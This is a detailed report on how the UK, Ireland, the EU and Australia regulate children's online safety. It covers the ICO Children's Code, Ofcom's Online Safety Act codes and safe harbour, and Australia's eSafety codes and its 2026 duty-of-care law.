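A nudge is a design feature that steers users towards the choice the designer prefers. The ICO's examples include a large green "yes" beside a small-print "no", and a low-privacy option that takes one click when the alternative takes six. Companies must not use nudges to lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their protection. They should not preselect an older age range on a sign-up screen. They can nudge children towards more protection, particularly young children, for whom the ICO suggests plain rules and a prompt to ask a parent.

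The draft had also banned nudges that led children to "extend their use" of a service. Companies objected that this was a matter of wellbeing, not data protection. The ICO removed the phrase from the headline standard and covered the subject in the standard on detrimental use of data, which applies only to features that rely on personal data. That standard covers autoplay that chooses the next video from a child's history, but may not cover an endless page that is the same for everybody. Both can keep children awake, but the code may treat them differently because the ICO's powers are limited.

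The standard on detrimental use also gives some legal weight to voluntary codes. It bars companies from using children's data in ways that go against industry codes of practice, and the ICO names the advertising industry's rules and the press's editorial code as relevant. Breaching a code that has no legal sanction of its own can therefore help show that a company has treated a child unfairly under the GDPR.

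### The press and free expression

Denham and Wood had expected most resistance to come from technology companies, so objections from newspapers surprised them. Publishers feared that age checks would make it harder for readers to reach the news, and that restrictions on profiling would reduce their advertising income.

The ICO had no power to exempt a whole sector, but it agreed a set of answers with publishers that ministers included in the explanatory memorandum. News sites would not need formal age verification, and a typed birth date could be enough. Publishers that followed the press's editorial code and controlled what they showed might also be able to justify switching on personalised news by default, but would still need consent for the cookies. These answers apply more easily to established newspapers than to independent bloggers outside any press code.

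On the wider question of free expression, the ICO's reply was that it does not regulate content. A company may host a video that the ICO would not want it to recommend to a child, and the child remains free to search for it. This is a real distinction, but recommendations determine much of what people see, so a rule about recommending affects how far lawful speech travels. Denham and Wood pointed out in the IAPP article that nobody had challenged the code in a British court after two years. That is weak evidence of its lawfulness, since a company has little reason to sue over a code that does not bind it directly. (A similar Californian law soon ran into trouble in the courts.)

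### Legal effect and the transition year

Breaking the code is not in itself an offence. The ICO has to find a breach of the GDPR or PECR, and the penalties are those of data protection law. The draft referred to action against companies that broke "this code and the GDPR", but the final version mentions only the legislation. James had told Parliament that failure to follow the code would "weigh particularly heavily" against a company that had also broken the GDPR. In the final text, the ICO promised to consider a company's size and its efforts to conform, but also to act more severely where it saw harm to children than in cases involving other kinds of data.

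Companies had until 2 September 2021 to adapt new and existing services. The ICO and the courts had to take the code into account only from that date. Toy makers did not have to recall stock or alter production runs already scheduled. Brexit widened the code's reach. While EU rules still applied, the code did not cover services with an office elsewhere in the European Economic Area but none in the UK. After the Brexit transition ended in December 2020, it covered those that targeted British users. The large platforms announced many of their changes as the deadline approached. *Impact of regulation on children’s digital lives* (Wood, 2024) found that announcements by four of them peaked in 2021.

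Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a duty to Article 25 of the UK GDPR to take account of children's need for higher protection. Companies must consider how best to protect and support children, and take into account that children may be less aware of the risks and have different needs as they grow up. According to *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, this puts the code's core principles into an Act but does not turn the code itself into binding legislation. The ICO can therefore rely on a duty that mentions children directly, where before it had to argue mostly from general principles such as fairness. The maximum fine for breaching Article 25 is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is less than the maximum for breaching those principles.

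### A video app with 14-year-old users

Suppose that a company runs an app for sharing short videos. It designed the app for adults, but it accepts anyone who types in a birth date that makes them at least 13, and many of its British users are 14. They are an identifiable group of users, so the code applies. The company has to carry out a DPIA, and its main findings might lead to these changes:

| The app before the code | What the company should do for a 14-year-old |
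|---|---|
| New accounts are public | Make them private, so that only people the child has allowed can see the videos |
| Each video shows where the user filmed it | Switch location off, and if the child shares it, switch it off again after the session |
| One "personalisation" setting, already on, covers recommendations and advertising | Offer a separate setting for each, both off at the start |
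| The next video, chosen from the user's history, plays automatically | Let the child decide whether to continue |
| A bright "Go public" button sits beside a faint "Not now" | Present the choices equally and explain what going public means |
| The rules promise that the app does not tolerate bullying, but nobody handles reports | Deal with reports quickly, as the company's own rules promise |

The recommendation feed is difficult because the company may argue that personalised videos are its core service, so there is nothing to switch off. That argument would probably fail, since the ICO interprets "core service" narrowly and the app could instead show videos from people the child follows, or a general selection suitable for teenagers. It might be stronger for an app that had no other way of presenting videos. If the child turns recommendations on, the company must still exclude material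 such as videos promoting self-harm or anorexia.

Checking users' ages is another problem. Public videos and detailed viewing histories are not low-risk, so a typed birth date alone is unlikely to be enough. The company could estimate ages from how people use the app or use an outside checking service, and it does not have to demand passports. It could also give every new user the protective settings and let adults change them, which avoids collecting more data but would be unpopular with users who want an audience.

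Other parts of the business can stay as they are. Adults can keep public accounts, and the company can show teenagers advertisements based on the video they are watching instead of their past behaviour. A 14-year-old can agree to personalised advertising, but a 12-year-old would need a parent's consent. A 14-year-old musician who wants strangers to hear her songs can make her account public after reading the explanation.

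### From the charter and the 2009 principles to the code

The right to know became the transparency standard, under which companies briefly explain a use of data when it begins. The right to remove became more precise but narrower. The ICO expects prominent tools with functions such as "delete all my data", and the GDPR normally gives companies a month to respond, but the tools cover only data that children have a right to erase under the GDPR. The right to informed and conscious use is partly covered by the rules on nudges and personalised autoplay, which don't apply to features that prolong use but need no personal data. Little remained of digital literacy beyond duties to provide explanations and resources for parents. The government's list had also included access to independent specialist advocates on data rights, but none of the 15 standards requires it.

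The ICO kept private profiles, clear information and easy reporting from the 2009 European principles. The principles had offered private profiles as one possible measure among several, but the code makes them the expected setting for every service it covers, including those of companies that would never have signed a pledge. The code also requires a child's choice before friends of friends can see a private profile, which networks in 2011 could allow while still calling the profile private.

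The sixth standard, on policies, deals with the broken promises that testers had recorded. If a company tells children that it moderates chat but does not, its collection of their data may be unfair and therefore unlawful. Some respondents predicted that companies would promise less. The ICO replied that other standards limit how children's data can be used whatever a company promises. Those limits do not cover matters such as how strictly a service moderates its users' conversations, so companies still have an incentive to promise less about them.

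The ICO dropped the principle on removing illegal content, which was outside its field. It also did not adopt the public declarations and scheduled tests that had made the 2009 scheme unusual. A company must prepare a data protection impact assessment and show it to the ICO on request, but publishing it is only good practice. The ICO planned its own audits and can demand internal documents that the European testers never saw. But researchers and parents may have less information than in 2009 for comparing a company's promises with its product.

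## The UK Online Safety Act and its children's codes, 2017 to 2025

Parliament had legislated on online safety some months before Kidron won her clause in the Data Protection Bill. The Digital Economy Act became law in April 2017 and mostly concerned matters such as broadband and copyright. It also provided for a code for social media companies and age checks for pornography, but neither changed much in practice.

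### The Digital Economy Act and its abandoned age checks

Section 103 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 required the government to write a code about bullying and other conduct that insults, intimidates or humiliates people. Social media companies were to give users a way to report such conduct, have a process for handling the reports, mention both in their terms of service, and tell the public what action they took. The government published the code in April 2019. Although the Act required the code, no regulator checked whether companies followed it and there was no penalty for ignoring it, so it had about as much force as the pledges of 2009. Ministers had reason to doubt that companies would cooperate. In May 2018 Matt Hancock, then the cabinet minister for digital policy, said he had invited 14 companies to talks and only four had come.

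The age checks were meant to be compulsory. Commercial pornography sites would have to make sure that under-18s could not normally see their material, and the government chose the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which rates films, as regulator. If a site refused, the BBFC would be able to ask payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with it, and could have internet providers block it. Ofcom can now ask a court for similar measures.

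Ministers missed their first target date, in April 2018, and later set a new one of 15 July 2019. A month before that deadline, Jeremy Wright, Hancock's successor, told MPs that his department had failed to notify the European Commission of the BBFC's guidance, as EU rules on technical standards required. He expected this to delay the scheme by about six months. In October 2019 the next minister, Nicky Morgan, dropped the scheme and said the government would pursue its aims through a wider law on online harms.

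The missed notification explains the delay but not the decision to abandon the scheme, since the ICO's code went through the same procedure a few months later without trouble. The scheme had deeper weaknesses. It applied only to commercial pornography sites, and regulations exempted most sites on which pornography made up less than a third of the content. A teenager turned away by a pornography site could still have found similar videos on a social network. Privacy campaigners also feared that age checks would create records of people's viewing habits, and the government responded with a voluntary certification scheme for age-check firms. By October 2019 ministers had also published plans for a law covering social media, which made the narrow and unpopular age-check scheme easier to abandon. The UK then went without compulsory age checks on most pornography sites for almost six years.

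### The duty-of-care proposal

Morgan's preferred plans drew on an idea from Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a trustee of the charity Carnegie UK. In 2018 they proposed that social media companies should owe their users a statutory duty of care, enforced by a regulator. The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group that Woods now advises, describes their reasoning in its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*. They argued that a social network is responsible for the space it has created, much as a property owner is responsible for a building that the public can enter.

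Woods and Perrin took the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 as their model. Before that Act, Britain had separate safety rules for different workplaces. In 1966 a heap of mining waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The mining rules didn't cover the disaster because they protected miners, and no miner was hurt. Woods and Perrin saw a similar danger in a law that listed online harms one by one, because a new product could cause a harm that was not on the list.

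Under their proposal, a company would identify the hazards in its own service, reduce them, and keep checking whether its measures worked. The regulator would judge the company's level of care rather than rule on each post. It would look at how the company took down harmful material, including how many moderators it employed, how it trained them and how users could appeal. A company could get some decisions wrong and still meet its duty. The duty would also cover design choices unrelated to any particular post, such as one-tap sharing, livestreaming and counters that reward popularity.

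The government adopted much of this in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019, which proposed a duty of care, an independent regulator, and codes of practice that companies could depart from if they could justify an alternative that worked at least as well. But the White Paper also listed 23 kinds of harm, and the eventual Act defined most of its children's duties by kinds of content. The Online Safety Act Network regards this as a departure from the original idea, partly because a law based on content has difficulty covering harms that come purely from design, such as compulsive use encouraged by a service's features. The ICO can restrict only features that rely on personal data, so an endless feed of harmless videos that is identical for every user may fall outside both regimes.

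### Voluntary codes while Parliament deliberated

More than four years passed between the White Paper and the Act. The law firm HFW attributes the delays partly to leadership changes in the governing Conservative Party and partly to controversy over free speech. After a long dispute, ministers withdrew proposed duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults and kept those protecting children.

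Meanwhile, the government returned to voluntary codes for the gravest offences. In March 2020 the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published 11 Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse, after consulting Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Roblox, Snap and Twitter. The principles covered known abuse images, grooming, livestreaming and search results, among other subjects. In December 2020 the Home Office published a voluntary interim code that explained how companies could put the principles into practice. It intended the code to last only until the new regulator could issue a statutory one. Neither document carried penalties, but their subjects, including the detection of known images and protection against grooming, reappeared in Ofcom's first codes.

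Ofcom also gained some experience on a smaller scale from November 2020, when it began regulating video-sharing platforms established in the UK, including TikTok and Snapchat, under rules that came from EU law. Most other social networks and search engines had no British regulator for user safety until the Online Safety Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023.

### What the Act asks of a company

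The Act's duties for children apply in order, because each step determines what the company must do next. An example is the short-video app that accepts anyone who types in a suitable birth date and has many 14-year-old users in Britain.

**Children's access assessment.** The company first asks whether children can normally access all or part of its service. Ofcom says it may answer "no" only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps children out. A typed birth date does not qualify. If children can get in, the company asks whether a significant number of them use the service, or whether it is the kind of service likely to attract them. Like the ICO, Ofcom has set no figure for "significant". The app plainly meets the test, and Ofcom expected most services without strong age checks to meet it too. Companies had to finish this assessment by 16 April 2025.

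**Children's risk assessment.** The company must then estimate how likely children are to encounter each kind of harmful content on its service and how badly it could affect them. It must consider children of different ages separately and examine its own features, algorithms and business model. In the app's case, the company might find that few users post videos promoting eating disorders but that the recommendation system keeps showing them to girls who have watched dieting videos. The company must keep a written record, which Ofcom can request. The largest services must also send their assessments to Ofcom and publish a summary, so outsiders will see more of them than of an ordinary data protection impact assessment. The first assessments were due by 24 July 2025.

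**Safety duties.** The strength of the duty depends on the kind of content and the kind of service.

| Kind of content | Examples | Duty on services where users share content | Duty on search services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography; content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it | Minimise the risk that children encounter it |
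| Priority content | Bullying, incitement to hatred, serious violence, dangerous stunts | Protect children in the age groups that the company judges to be at risk | Minimise the risk for those age groups |
| Non-designated content | Content that promotes despair or shames people for their bodies | Protect the age groups at risk, if the company's assessment has identified such content | Minimise the risk for those age groups, on the same condition |

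Parliament wrote the lists of primary priority and priority content, and only ministers can amend them. The category in the last row is open-ended, and Ofcom used it to name depression content and body-shaming content, which Ofcom considers harmful when children see a lot of it. This keeps a little of what Woods and Perrin wanted, although the harm must still come from content.

The Act requires services to use highly effective age checks for primary priority content, such as pornography, unless their terms of service ban that content for everyone. This gives a video app an incentive to ban pornography, because a ban is cheaper than checking every user's age. The app must still apply its rules consistently and keep pornography away from children. The exception's effect therefore depends heavily on whether Ofcom checks what the app actually removes.

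### Codes and section 49

The safety duties are broad, so Parliament required Ofcom to write codes recommending specific measures. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must consult ministers, companies, users, victims, children's representatives and the Information Commissioner, among others. It then submits a draft to the Secretary of State, who can order changes for limited reasons such as national security or public safety but cannot require Ofcom to recommend a particular measure. Normally the draft then goes before Parliament, and Ofcom can issue it unless either House votes against it within 40 days. The code takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it.

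Section 49 makes these codes a safe harbour, so a company that takes all the recommended measures that apply to its service counts as meeting the safety duty. The Act also obliges companies to have regard to users' free expression and privacy, and a company that takes the recommended measures with their built-in safeguards counts as meeting those duties too. Following the code therefore also largely protects a company against complaints that it restricted adults' expression or intruded on their privacy too much.

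A company that chooses its own method loses both protections. Ofcom accepts alternatives that protect children at least as well as its recommended measures. If the video app stopped recommending videos and showed everyone only the accounts they follow, the company would have to record its reasoning, pay particular attention to free expression and privacy, and satisfy Ofcom that its method protected children across the whole service. The new feed might well be safer than a filtered one, but the company would have to prove it, whereas a competitor with a filtered feed would only have to show that it had installed the filter.

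Section 49 does not let a company meet its duty to assess risks by following Ofcom's codes, because the codes do not cover that duty. The company's risk assessment also determines which measures apply to it. If the app's managers rate the risk of eating disorder content as low, fewer measures apply, and following those still counts as compliance. A company that assesses its risks honestly can therefore have to spend more than one that understates them, unless Ofcom checks. Ofcom said it would examine assessments from the largest social networks and from some smaller, riskier services.

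### The Protection of Children Codes

Ofcom consulted on its children's codes in May 2024 and received 132 written responses. It also held workshops and interviews with 112 children aged 8 to 17. Most of the children supported the proposals, and some said they were overdue, but many doubted they would work because other children would find ways round them. In Ofcom's tracking survey, 59% of 13- to 17-year-olds reported encountering potentially harmful content within a four-week period.

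Ofcom published the final codes on 24 April 2025, at the end of the 18 months Parliament had allowed. One code covers services where users share content and the other covers search services. Together they contain more than 40 measures, many of which apply only to services above a certain size or level of risk. A service counts as large if it has more than seven million monthly users in the UK. The codes came into force on 25 July.

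The riskiest services should use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from harmful content. Lazarus (2026), a presentation on the Act, lists Ofcom's four criteria. A method must be technically accurate in tests, robust in real use, reliable enough to give the same result from trustworthy evidence, and fair to different groups of people. Ofcom did not set a minimum accuracy rate. It named methods that could qualify, such as photo identification, credit card checks and facial age estimation, and let companies choose. Ofcom said this flexibility would encourage innovation, but it also makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether its facial scan is good enough.

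Under the measure, adults now have to prove their age to see some legal material. It also leaves a gap for younger children, because the first code did not require social networks with a minimum age of 13 to enforce that limit with strong checks. If a network does not use such checks, Ofcom expects it to assume that younger children are present and protect them accordingly. Governments later considered enforcing a minimum age for its own sake.

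**Recommendations.** Ofcom calls personalised recommendations children's main route to harmful content. Services with a medium or high risk of such content have to adjust their recommendation systems. According to the law firm White & Case's *UK Online Safety Act*, these systems should leave out potentially harmful content or give it little prominence, depending on its kind. Because the rule covers potentially harmful content, the company does not have to wait for a moderator to review a video. The app in the example would have to remove suspected eating disorder videos from children's feeds, which it could do only if it knew which users were children or filtered everyone's feed.

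Under the ICO's Children's Code, recommendations based on a child's history should be off until the child turns them on, whereas Ofcom allows personalised feeds and regulates what appears in them. A company has to satisfy both regulators, and one that keeps personalised feeds off by default would also find Ofcom's rule easier to meet.

**Moderation and complaints.** All services where users share content need a way to review harmful material and act on it quickly. Large services, and services with several significant risks, also need written internal policies and enough resources to moderate at scale. Ofcom recommends 14 measures on reporting and complaints, the largest group. An easy-to-find complaints process with a duty to act is a more demanding version of what the social networks promised in 2009.

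Under the codes, each company should name one person who is accountable for children's safety. Where the relevant measures apply, its most senior body should review its handling of risks every year, and its staff should follow a code of conduct on protecting children. These governance measures make it harder for senior managers to claim they were not told about a risk. Children on riskier services should also be able to decline a group chat invitation before being added.

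### Default settings against grooming

The private-by-default rule is in a different code. Ofcom had published its codes on illegal content on 16 December 2024, and they came into force the following March. Since grooming is a crime, Ofcom put the settings meant to prevent it there. Dawes (2024), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to parliamentary committee chairs, set out what the settings should do:

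- Other users cannot see a child's profile, location or list of connections by default.
- Accounts that are not connected to the child cannot send direct messages.
- The service does not suggest the child as someone to add, or show the child in similar lists.
- The child receives information about the risks of sharing personal details.

This version of the rule is more exact than any earlier one. On the Danish site Arto, for example, the "private" setting left a child's contact list visible, so a groomer could see the names of the child's friends. Ofcom's measure hides that list and also blocks messages from strangers, which a private profile alone may not do. One drawback is that a grandparent or a new classmate may have to make contact another way first.

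However, the rule covers fewer services than the ICO's. Ofcom aimed it at services with a high risk of grooming, including small ones. *Holes not fixed*, a response by Kidron's 5Rights Foundation, objected that the Children's Code already expects private settings on every service that children are likely to use. This is a fair criticism of Ofcom's ambition, but the Children's Code still applies to the other services, so children there kept their protection. Enforcing private settings on a low-risk hobby forum, for example, is left to the ICO.

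The settings also depend on services knowing which users are children, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 gets an adult's settings. Ofcom acknowledged the problem in April 2025, when it said it would propose highly effective age assurance to protect children from grooming.

### Had companies already done what the codes asked?

Critics accused Ofcom of writing down what the industry was already doing. Ofcom partly agreed in *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, published with the illegal content codes. It said some measures were meant to raise standards across the industry, while others worked by "codifying things that some of the providers are already doing" and pushing riskier competitors to follow. It also noted that a company with a measure already in place would pay very little extra.

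Ofcom's method for choosing measures made this likely. For each one it weighed how common and serious the harm was, whether the measure worked, what it cost, how it affected free expression and privacy, and what new risks it might create. Evidence that a measure works usually comes from a company that has tried it. Ofcom explained that it could know about a risk without knowing how to reduce it proportionately. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, compared this standard of proof to a criminal court's. Other groups wanted Ofcom to act where there were signs of harm, even if it had little evidence about the remedy. That would have let Ofcom recommend untried designs, but some might have failed, and measures such as scanning or banning users can harm people who have done nothing wrong.

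The accusation fits the default settings well but age checks badly. The largest platforms had announced private accounts and similar protections for teenagers around 2021, when the Children's Code took effect, so for them Ofcom was largely writing down a practice that another regulator had already brought about. Smaller services that had not changed had more to do. On age checks, Ofcom accurately called the need to establish which users are children "a fundamental change to existing practice". A typed birth date had been the usual check since before the 2009 principles, and the previous attempt to replace it on pornography sites had collapsed.

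### Ceilings and floors

A code that only copied good practice would still help if companies treated it as a minimum, but section 49 gives them a reason to treat it as a maximum. In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) argues that this guarantee turns Ofcom's codes into "ceilings rather than floors", and she wants Parliament to repeal it. Her evidence is that recent changes at the four largest platforms consist more of parental controls and other tools than of protective defaults. This is suggestive at best, because the large platforms had already installed many defaults, as she acknowledges, and the children's codes were in force for only part of the period she discusses.

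Responses to Ofcom's consultation give a more direct reason for concern. A few companies said they already took measures that had no equivalent in Ofcom's proposals. They could drop those measures and stay within the safe harbour as long as they took the ones on Ofcom's list. Several charities warned of this. Airbnb said a company might follow a prescriptive measure because it was safe to do so, even if it could have invested in something more effective. Clean Up the Internet, which campaigns on anonymous abuse, warned that "manifestly unsafe platforms" could claim to comply. It gave the example of identity verification, which Ofcom left out of the codes although its register of risks linked anonymous accounts to several of the harms.

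The Online Safety Act Network proposed that Ofcom add a measure to the codes recommending that every company deal with all the risks found in its own assessment. A company could then no longer record a serious risk, take the steps listed in the codes, and leave that risk unaddressed. Ofcom refused, saying that Parliament required each measure to be clear and detailed enough for a company to know what to do. It also said that it could not assess the cost of a measure without knowing what compliance would involve, and that the Act required proportionate steps, not the removal of every risk.

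These legal constraints are real, but Ofcom still included some general measures, such as setting performance targets, that leave companies wide discretion over how to carry them out. It is not obvious why a company can understand an instruction to set suitable targets but not one to take proportionate steps against a risk it has itself described. The 5Rights Foundation asked Ofcom to publish a legal opinion on how far Ofcom could use measures defined by their outcome, and on whether a company had to switch off a risky feature when no remedy existed. Ofcom replied that its summary of its legal duties already made the limits of its powers clear.

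Ofcom made a smaller concession by strengthening the governance measures, so that companies must track and report internally on the risks that remain after they have followed the code. They do not have to remove those risks, but the written record could be awkward for a company if a child later came to harm.

The Online Safety Act Network's *Statement on Ofcom's Illegal Harms Code of Practice*, signed by 23 organisations and individuals, also complained that evidence from victims' groups had changed almost nothing in the final codes, while comments from industry had weakened several measures. For instance, the illegal content code now required companies to take illegal material down quickly only where this was "technically feasible". According to the statement, Ofcom made that change after comments from a small number of industry respondents, and victims' groups learned of it only when Ofcom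 published the final version. The statement accepted that interpreting the Act involved judgement, but objected that Ofcom had repeatedly chosen the cautious reading.

### Whether certainty was worth the price

Ofcom's main defence was that it needed to act quickly. Companies had no enforceable safety duties until the first codes were in force, so writing a more ambitious code would have delayed those duties. Ofcom conceded that it could not easily write the most far-reaching codes quickly. It planned to confirm most of the measures it had proposed in 2023, begin enforcing them against the worst offenders, and add more later. The Digital Economy Act supports this argument, since ministers spent more than two years preparing age checks that never took effect. Ofcom's children's codes were in force 21 months after the Online Safety Act became law.

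Certainty should also speed up compliance, particularly by the many very small services under the Act, for which a list of steps is more useful than a duty to be proportionate. Google and techUK worried that companies would be penalised for choosing another method, which suggests that even large firms value a guaranteed way to comply. But companies can act quickly without a guarantee. The large platforms changed their settings in 2021 to prepare for the Children's Code, although following it gave them only useful evidence of compliance. Clear instructions probably do more than legal immunity to speed up compliance, and Ofcom could still give them if Parliament repealed section 49, though small companies might then pay more for legal advice.

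The defence also assumes that Ofcom will keep raising the standard. In December 2024 Ofcom promised a further consultation the following spring, which it published on 30 June 2025. In June 2026 ministers laid before Parliament the resulting amendments on crises that threaten public safety. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026) would require large or high-risk services to have a plan for sudden surges of violent or hateful content, and large services to have a direct channel for the police. Ofcom left two places in the code's numbering for other moderation measures proposed in the same consultation, but these had not reached Parliament eighteen months after Ofcom's December 2024 promise.

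## Australia, Ireland and the European Union, 2015 to 2026

Australia put a public official in charge of children's safety on social networks in 2015, when Britain and the EU still relied on codes that no regulator could enforce. The Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act created a Children's eSafety Commissioner, whose main task was to get cyberbullying material taken down quickly. Parliament later extended the job to adults and shortened the title to eSafety Commissioner. The office is known as eSafety.

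The 2015 Act sorted social networks into two tiers. Companies applied to join tier 1, and had to ban cyberbullying in their terms of use, run a complaints scheme and name a contact for the Commissioner. If a child complained to the network and the post was still up 48 hours later, the Commissioner could ask for its removal, but a tier 1 company faced no fine for refusing. The minister could place a large network in tier 2, where the same request became a legal notice backed by a penalty. Twitter was in tier 1, and Facebook and YouTube were in tier 2. A tier 1 company that kept ignoring requests could lose that status and be placed in tier 2.

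Companies in the voluntary tier therefore knew what would replace it if they failed, unlike companies under the European principles of 2009. But the scheme dealt with one post at a time, after a child had seen it, and did not cover default settings or recommendations. The Online Safety Act 2021 abolished the tiers and made removal notices binding on all the services it covered.

### Expectations that a company must report on but need not meet

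eSafety approached design through persuasion. In 2019 it published its Safety by Design principles, which asked companies to take responsibility for users' safety, give users control and be open about their methods. The Online Safety Act Network, in its submission to the Australian review of the 2021 Act, agreed that safety should never be entirely the user's job. But it found that the principles paid more attention to dealing with harmful posts than to how a service's design and business model encourage them.

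The 2021 Act went further with the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which the minister issued in January 2022. They included a version of the private-by-default rule, under which one reasonable step for a service that children use is to set its privacy and safety settings to the most restrictive level by default. As in the 2009 principles, this was an example of what a company might do.

A company that falls short of the Expectations pays no penalty. However, eSafety can order it to explain in detail how it is meeting them, and can seek a fine if it doesn't answer properly, as it did with X in 2023. Arto, the Danish site that declared in 2009 that its profiles were public, could have done the same in Australia without being fined. Under the Expectations, though, eSafety chooses the questions and can publish the replies. In December 2022 it reported that Apple and Microsoft did not look for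 known images of child abuse in files stored on iCloud and OneDrive. eSafety considered both services again six months later, when it decided on the first industry codes.

### How industry lost two of its codes

The 2021 Act divided the online industry into eight sections, and the Commissioner asked trade associations to draft a code for each. Australian officials call this co-regulation. According to an Australian Senate committee report, the work had two phases. The first dealt with child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material, extreme crime and violence, and drug-related content. The second covered pornography, other high-impact material and simulated gambling.

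The Commissioner could register a code only if it gave the community appropriate safeguards. A registered code applied to every company in that section of the industry, including those that had no part in writing it. If a draft was inadequate, she could write an industry standard herself. A company that broke a code would first be directed to comply and risked a fine only if it ignored the direction, whereas a company that broke a standard could be fined straight away. An association with a weak draft therefore risked losing control of the text, and its members risked losing the warning that came before a fine.

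The associations sent in drafts in November 2022. In February 2023 Julie Inman Grant, the Commissioner, told them that the drafts were not good enough and gave them another chance. They submitted final versions on 31 March, and she announced her decisions on 1 June:

| Code | Decision |
|---|---|
| Social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers, equipment | Accepted |
| Search engines | Decision postponed so that industry could address generative AI |
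| Relevant electronic services, such as messaging, email, dating sites and online games | Refused |
| Designated internet services, such as most other apps and websites and online file storage | Refused |

The refusals covered a lot of the internet. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) calls designated internet services a very broad category, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) described the two refused sections as the broadest of all. eSafety mainly objected that the drafts did not commit enough services to detecting known child abuse material. People could share or keep such images using email, messaging and cloud storage, and eSafety thought a code that left those services unchecked failed the test. eSafety (2023) also said it could seek injunctions and fines of almost A$700,000 a day for continuing breaches of the codes it had accepted.

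The draft code for search engines did not cover the chatbots and image generators that companies had begun to build into search after the associations had done much of their drafting. Industry revised the code, and eSafety registered it in September 2023. Communications Alliance (2023), one of the associations, welcomed the registration of the other five codes as recognition of the "substantial safeguards" they provided.

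Inman Grant then wrote the two missing sets of rules. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *What are the RES/DIS codes and why do they matter* warned that companies would have to scan people's emails, photos and cloud storage, partly with machine learning. This objection is stronger when a service looks for new abuse images than when it looks for known ones. Software that compares files with digital fingerprints of known images seldom makes mistakes. Software that tries to recognise new images is less reliable, and an error could expose an innocent family's photographs to a moderator. Both methods are also difficult to reconcile with end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading what its users send.

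The final standards included some concessions. Companies had to detect known material where this was technically feasible and reasonably practicable, but they did not have to build a weakness into encryption. Those that could not scan had to take other suitable action. According to eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content*, the standards also covered some generative AI services that lacked controls against producing such material, including apps that "nudify" photographs of real people.

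eSafety registered both standards in June 2024, and they took effect that December, a year after the first five codes. So the refusal brought stricter rules, but the two broadest parts of the industry had no binding rules on this material in the meantime. That is a real cost of rejecting a draft, and a regulator with less patience or fewer staff might have settled for a weaker code.

The second phase went more smoothly. In June 2025 eSafety registered codes for search engines, internet providers and business hosting services. Inman Grant said she had asked for "additional safety commitments" on the rest, and she registered the remaining six codes that September. All nine were in force by March 2026. She refused none, and by then industry had good reason to believe she would refuse a code if she found it inadequate. Parliament had also raised the maximum penalty under the scheme to A$49.5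 million in late 2024.

Private profiles came into this regime partly through the gaming platform Roblox, which told eSafety in September 2025 that it would make the accounts of under-16s private by default and stop adults from contacting them without a parent's consent. eSafety tested the service, much as the European evaluators had done in 2009, and found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without that consent. In August 2026 Roblox gave eSafety a court-enforceable undertaking to fix this, according to The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026). If Roblox breaks the undertaking, eSafety can ask a court to enforce it, which the European Commission could not do with any of the 2009 signatories.

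### A duty of care in place of the codes

Australia has now decided to replace much of this system. An independent review of the 2021 Act recommended a single duty of care. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* summarises the review's finding that the unenforceable Expectations and the enforceable codes had provided important protections but were "no longer sufficient". The codes covered only certain kinds of material, so a company could comply fully with its code while running a service that kept a 13-year-old awake until three in the morning.

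The Australian Government published its plans in May 2026 and a draft bill on 8 September. The *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would require anyone who runs an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company would have to consider how likely and how serious a harm is, what it knows or ought to know, and what remedies exist. It would consider cost last, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This wording is close to that of workplace safety law, which Woods and Perrin also used as a model in Britain.

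The draft treats design more directly than the UK Act does. It lists features that count as having negative effects on behaviour, and under-16s on social media should not encounter them at all:

- recommendations based on information linked to the user's account
- feeds with no end
- counts of views, followers and similar reactions
- posts that disappear after a limited time
- any of the last three that a service reserves for people with accounts

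The list would therefore cover the kind of endless feed that may go unregulated by both British regulators. But a company would have no reason to develop a safer endless feed for 15-year-olds, since the draft does not distinguish between good and bad ones.

The draft would also allow eSafety and approved university researchers to test how a service responds by using false accounts, or "sock puppet" identities, even if the company's terms forbid it. The testers who posed as 11-year-olds in 2009 had the Commission's backing but no law of this kind. The minister or eSafety could also make rules giving researchers access to companies' data, which testing from outside cannot provide.

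Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026, after a Senate inquiry and amendments in both Houses. The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and accepted a maximum penalty of 5% of global revenue instead of the A$109 million it had proposed (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). The American ambassador said that vaguely defined harms with such penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) had criticised the draft as narrow because, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, it was unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or freedom of expression.

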